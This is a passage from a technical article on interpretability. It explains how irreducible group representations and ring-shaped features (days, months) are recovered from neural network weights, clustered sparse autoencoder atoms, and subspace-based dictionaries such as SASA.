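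This defence applies only to a particular SAE dictionary. The L1 penalty is lower for the 120 separate atoms, and a top-k constraint with k = 4 doesn't distinguish between them and the vertex atoms. The defence also depends on the network, since many trained S5 networks don't fit the ρ-set account and networks that square their neurons' inputs don't need a ρ-set. For the full group of rotations in two or more dimensions, no ρ-set of non-zero vectors exists, because every orbit is a whole sphere.

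S5 permutes the atoms of every dictionary in the table above, so checking for this property isn't enough to identify the right one. The neurons' weights provide the missing evidence because, in a complete circuit, they read the stored vector only along b₁ to b₅. An SAE trained only on the activations can't detect this.

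## How can the whole subspace be recovered, and has one been found in a language model?

Researchers who know the group can recover an irrep's subspace from a network's weights and check the result against the group's matrices. If they don't know the group, they can cluster the atoms of a trained SAE, or train a dictionary whose units are subspaces instead of directions. Both methods have found months arranged in a ring in language models, which fits a cyclic group. None of the features described below has been shown to be an irrep of dimension three or more, and the tests used on them were not designed to detect one.

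### When the group is known

Wu and colleagues found the vectors of a ρ-set in four main steps, starting from each neuron's left, right and output weights:

1. Fit the weights to the matrix entries of a single irrep, which gives the matrices A, B and C described earlier. A neuron counts as using the irrep if the fit explains more than about 90 per cent of the variance in all three sets of weights.
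2. Check the rank of the fitted matrices with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. If the largest piece accounts for nearly all of A, then A is close to abᵀ for two vectors a and b.
3. Check that a is nearly the same in every neuron that uses the irrep, and cluster the vectors b with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points around a chosen number of centres.
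4. Apply ρ(x) to each centre, for every x in the group, and check that the result lands close to another centre.

A good fit in the first step is unlikely to be an accident, since random weights would reach only 13.3 per cent on average for the standard representation. The fit identifies the irrep but not how the neuron uses it. For example, the standard character fits perfectly, with A equal to the identity matrix.

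The rank check excludes the character, because its matrix is the 4 × 4 identity, which has rank four. If A has rank one, the neuron reads one stored vector, ρ(x)a, along one direction, b. Any other direction would also give a rank-one matrix, so rank one doesn't show that b is special. According to the theory of He and colleagues, networks that square their neurons' inputs also end up with rank one, and they don't need a ρ-set. The expected rank also depends on the irrep. In preliminary tests, Wu and colleagues found rank two for complex irreps and rank four for quaternionic ones.

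K-means returns as many centres as one asks for, whatever the data, so the evidence is how tight the clusters are. One also has to fix the signs before clustering, because flipping the signs of both a and b leaves abᵀ unchanged. The vectors b are comparable only once the vectors a all point the same way.

The permutation test is the most specific of the four. For five centres and 120 permutations it makes 600 comparisons, which five unrelated vectors would not be expected to pass. It requires orthogonal matrices, because other matrices would change the lengths and angles that the test compares. It also needs a strict tolerance, since a large set of centres will have a member near almost any vector. The test does not measure how the neurons combine, so even a perfect result is possible when some pairs of centres have no neuron.

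Once the vectors are known, so is the subspace. Put each neuron's vector b, scaled by the neuron's strength, into one row of a matrix V. Before the ReLU, the input x then contributes

$$V\rho(x)a$$

to the hidden layer. Whatever x is, this contribution lies in the span of V's columns. For the standard representation, that is a four-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional hidden layer.

Wu and colleagues also use a check that needs the group's multiplication table but not its irreps. For each answer z, they measure how much the score of z varies, relative to its average, across all input pairs whose product is z. The variation is zero if the network treats all inputs alike, as a complete ρ-set circuit does, but other circuits with the same symmetry would also pass.

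### Clustering the atoms of a sparse autoencoder

A language model comes with no list of group elements and no multiplication table. Engels and colleagues therefore start from an SAE. They expect a sparsity penalty to spread an irreducible feature over many similar atoms, so they look for those atoms and put the feature back together:

1. They cluster the atoms by cosine similarity.
2. They run many activations through the SAE and set every coefficient outside the cluster to zero. They drop the inputs that activate no atom in the cluster. What remains is the joint reconstruction, the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for.
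3. They apply PCA to these reconstructions and look for shapes such as circles, either by eye or with the separability and mixture indices.

The second step, joint reconstruction, matters most because it restores the whole shape of the feature and leaves out most of what else the model is representing at that moment. A single atom shows only one patch of the feature, and the raw activation includes everything else the model is representing.

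The method worked on synthetic data in which every point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. An SAE with 64 atoms learned atoms in both planes, and the clustering separated the atoms exactly by plane. This was an easy case, because the algorithm was given the number of clusters and the two circles never occurred together.

In GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly half of the clusters. Three contained rings, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. The scores therefore help narrow a search, but many clusters with no obvious meaning score just as well.

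Mistral 7B's SAEs had 65,536 atoms each, too many for the same algorithm. At layer 8, the researchers linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. If this threshold is too low, all the atoms merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, each atom ends up in its own cluster. The method gave about 2,700 clusters, of which the researchers inspected about 2,000. They found the rings for days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

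The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, and the ring's radius grows with it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. By contrast, the orbit of a vector under a group representation with orthogonal matrices has a fixed radius.

Days of the week and months repeat in a cycle, so their rings fit the two-dimensional irreps of the cyclic groups with 7 and 12 elements. GPT-2 also arranges years in a ring, even though 1999 does not lead back to 1900. A ring by itself is therefore not evidence that a model is representing a group.

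### Does the model compute with the ring?

Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday and which month comes four months after January. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right, and GPT-2 got only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has both rings, so a model can have a ring without being able to do this arithmetic.

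In Mistral and Llama, the researchers changed the stored day or month and observed the answer. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. Then they moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as copying the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore carries nearly all the information about the starting day that the later layers use.

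At layer 8, the plane found by clustering SAE atoms worked almost as well as a plane fitted directly to the prompts. The researchers measured success by subtracting the new answer's score from the original answer's score after the intervention, so a more negative difference is better. The average difference was −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the fitted plane. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane reached −2.32 while the fitted plane had no effect (0.029). This suggests that the SAE plane is less specific to one layer.

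The researchers also moved activations to points inside and outside the ring. At layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. The answer also lies on a circle, which became visible at layer 25 after they subtracted the parts of the activation that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days.

These tests make a good case that the models use a two-dimensional representation of a cyclic group, but they don't show that the models apply it exactly. An exactly symmetric network would add seven months correctly from every starting month or from none. In the full list of answers, Mistral is wrong for seven starting months and right for the other five. Adding seven days should give the same day, but Mistral names the wrong day for all seven starting days.

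### Would clustering find an irrep of S5?

Whether clustering can recover the whole subspace depends on which dictionary the SAE has learned. The following comparison is a calculation, not an experiment. In the dictionary with one atom for each of the 120 permutations, neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the links between them, so the atoms can form one cluster that jointly reconstructs the whole orbit.

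The five atoms along b₁ to b₅ can reconstruct the same orbit, but the cosine between any two of them is −0.25, so the threshold removes every link and the method returns five separate atoms. Clustering by direction therefore works when the SAE has split the feature into many pieces but fails when the SAE has found the most compact description.

As a remedy, Engels and colleagues suggest linking atoms that are often active together as well as atoms that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the number of inputs on which both atoms are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. For two of the five atoms on the 120-point orbit, this is 72/120, or 0.6, so they would stay linked. On the five-point orbit it is zero, because only one atom is active on each input. This matters little, since under Engels and colleagues' definitions the five-point orbit consists of separate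 features anyway.

The last step of the search must also change, because the indices score only planes. Engels and colleagues suggest that they may have found so few multidimensional features because most such features have more than two dimensions.

### Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Instead of reassembling a feature afterwards, one can train a dictionary that keeps it together. Such a dictionary consists of blocks, each with several directions, and sparsity applies to blocks. If zₖ is the vector of coefficients in block k, a group-sparse penalty has the form

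$$\lambda\sum_k |z_k|.$$

The penalty depends on the length of each block's vector, not on the individual coefficients, so rotating the axes within a block does not change it. For the 120 rearrangements of (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), a block with four perpendicular directions gives a penalty of 6.3λ per point. A conventional SAE needs 120 atoms to get its L1 penalty that low.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a related design called SASA. Each block has an encoder Eₖ, which turns the activation h into r coefficients, and a decoder Dₖ, which turns these back into a vector. For each input, SASA keeps the s blocks with the longest coefficient vectors and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

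$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|h_i-\hat h_i\big|^2+\lambda\sum_k\lVert D_kE_k\rVert_*,$$

where ĥ is the reconstruction and the last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It favours blocks that use few of their r directions.

They prove that this objective recovers a single feature under idealised conditions. The points must be spread evenly over a whole sphere in a d-dimensional subspace, only one block may be active, r must be at least d, and λ must be small enough. Every optimal solution then sends almost all the points to the same block, and that block's output spans the subspace. They don't extend the guarantee to several features at once.

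The theorem doesn't cover the orbits of S5, because they are finite, but a rough count suggests that the objective still favours the whole subspace. When λ is small, each direction that a block reconstructs adds about λ to the objective. One block for the standard representation therefore adds about 4λ, five blocks with one vertex each add about 5λ, and 120 blocks with one permutation each add about 120λ. An L1 penalty would instead favour separate atoms for the permutations.

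The block doesn't show which orbit the network stores. Its axes are arbitrary, so the directions b₁ to b₅ must still be worked out from the points inside the block or from the neurons' weights.

### Blocks that are too narrow or too wide

In SASA, the block width r is chosen before training and is the same for every block in the main experiments, but no single width suits all the irreps of S5.

Blocks of width two would have to split the four-dimensional standard representation. No plane in it is invariant, so the group's symmetry doesn't determine where to divide it. Any plane in it contains exactly half the variance, because the orbit has equal variance in every direction. Blocks of width four fit the standard representation but split the irreps of dimension five and six.

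Blocks of width six can hold any irrep of S5, but the standard representation would leave two dimensions free, and the sign representation needs only one. A group network uses all its irreps on every input, so if both share a block, only one block has to be active instead of two. Merging them doesn't change the nuclear norm penalty, which is the same for one map that acts on two perpendicular subspaces as for two separate maps. It lowers the group-sparse penalty above, just as using one SAE atom for two irreps gives a lower penalty than using two separate atoms.

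PCA within the block could separate irreps merged in this way. If all permutations are equally common, different irreps are uncorrelated and each has the same variance in all its directions. If the standard part fills four dimensions, a block containing both irreps from the main network of Chughtai and colleagues would have four directions with about 23 per cent of the variance each and one with 7 per cent. PCA could not separate two irreps with the same variance per direction.

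When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the width from six to two in GPT-2, mean absorption for families of concepts rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. Absorption occurs when a concept's main units are inactive or only weakly active on an example of the concept, and other units represent it instead.

The nuclear norm only partly corrects for excess width. In synthetic data, it lowered the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above one. Blocks for eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9. The effective rank of a block therefore doesn't directly give the dimension of its feature.

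### Subspace dictionaries in language and vision models

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of conventional SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each model had 24,576 decoder directions and trained on 300 million tokens with about 120 active coefficients per token. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best conventional SAE |
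|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in naming the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The family absorption scores are somewhat biased towards SASA because they compare a whole block of six directions with single atoms. Identifying a member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer test because every model can use up to six directions, and SASA does much better on it. SASA reconstructs activations slightly less well, and short descriptions of its blocks predict their activity less accurately, perhaps because one block covers several related values.

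In Mistral 7B, one SASA block contains the months as a complete ring in calendar order, but the months are not confined to that block. The researchers selected eight blocks that respond to month names, and the two most important supplied 67 per cent of the total activity. For a conventional SAE, they selected 77 atoms, and the 12 most important supplied 28 per cent.

In GPT-2, a single six-dimensional block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region. This could be one broad feature for time or several features that fit into the same block. The objective does little to separate such features.

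The researchers also tested whether the blocks affect Mistral's output. In prompts where the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1 per cent, removing the month block's component lowered it to 40.9 per cent. Adding a vector from that block to other prompts raised the probability from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The block therefore helps determine whether the model names a month, but these interventions don't test whether moving round the ring inside the block changes which month it names.

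A conventional SAE may work reasonably well for four-dimensional features. On synthetic data, a top-k SAE used about eight atoms for a four-dimensional feature, whether 32 or 64 atoms could be active at once. For a 16-dimensional feature, it used 32 atoms when 64 could be active, but 647 when only 32 could be. The irreps of S5 are closer in dimension to the four-dimensional feature.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same idea to vision models. All three of its block-sparse methods gave a shorter total description length for activations than dictionaries of single directions did. The concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions, so visual features with three or four dimensions seem to be common, but a feature's dimension doesn't show that a group acts on it.

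### What would count as a higher-dimensional irrep?

Showing that a language model uses an irrep of dimension three or more would require a subspace of that dimension and evidence that some operation in the task moves its points by fixed matrices. The rings for days come close to meeting the second condition, but they are two-dimensional and their group is abelian. The wider blocks in GPT-2 and Mistral could hold larger irreps, but Dalili and Mahdavi evaluate them on families of concepts for which nobody has defined a multiplication. The lack of a larger irrep in these results is therefore weak evidence that language models don't have any.

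Texts in which people repeatedly swap objects would be a more promising place to look, because tracking the objects means multiplying permutations. Even there, some positive results would not be evidence of a higher-dimensional representation, because a model that tracks only the parity of the swaps has just the one-dimensional sign representation.

Reading each object's place from the activations would not be enough either. The places of five objects, like the answers to the 25 coset checks, contain the standard matrix after a change of basis, even if the model tracks each object separately. It would be more informative to test whether a swap applies the same matrix to the stored vector wherever the objects are.

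### Why natural data breaks the symmetry

The small networks were trained on a nearly even sample of the group's multiplication table, but in text some days, months and arrangements occur more often than others. This unevenness affects both the measurements and the training.

Suppose a model stores the five-point orbit of b₅ exactly, but half of the inputs leave the object in place 5 where it is, and an eighth send it to each of the other four places. The variance is then 0.3125 along b₅ and 0.125 in each of the three perpendicular directions, whereas equal frequencies would give 0.2 in all four. PCA would therefore find one prominent direction and a three-dimensional remainder, although the stored points are the same in both cases.

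The proof that the variances are equal fails because it reorders a sum over the group, which is valid only if every term has the same weight. In this example, the 24 permutations that fix place 5 still leave the frequencies unchanged, so the covariance is symmetric under only those permutations. These permutations preserve the line through b₅ and the space perpendicular to it, and PCA splits the subspace into those two parts.

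Researchers can correct for this by balancing the prompts or by averaging the activations for each value before applying PCA. Engels and colleagues used balanced questions, in which every starting day appears equally often.

Balanced prompts can't undo the effect of unequal input frequencies on training. When all inputs are equally common, multiplying every input by a fixed element leaves the training loss unchanged, so no element has an advantage over another. When frequencies are unequal, a model can lower its loss by representing common values more accurately than rare ones. It may also store values that don't correspond to any element of the cyclic group. In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. Even the clearest rings in language models are therefore only approximately orbits.
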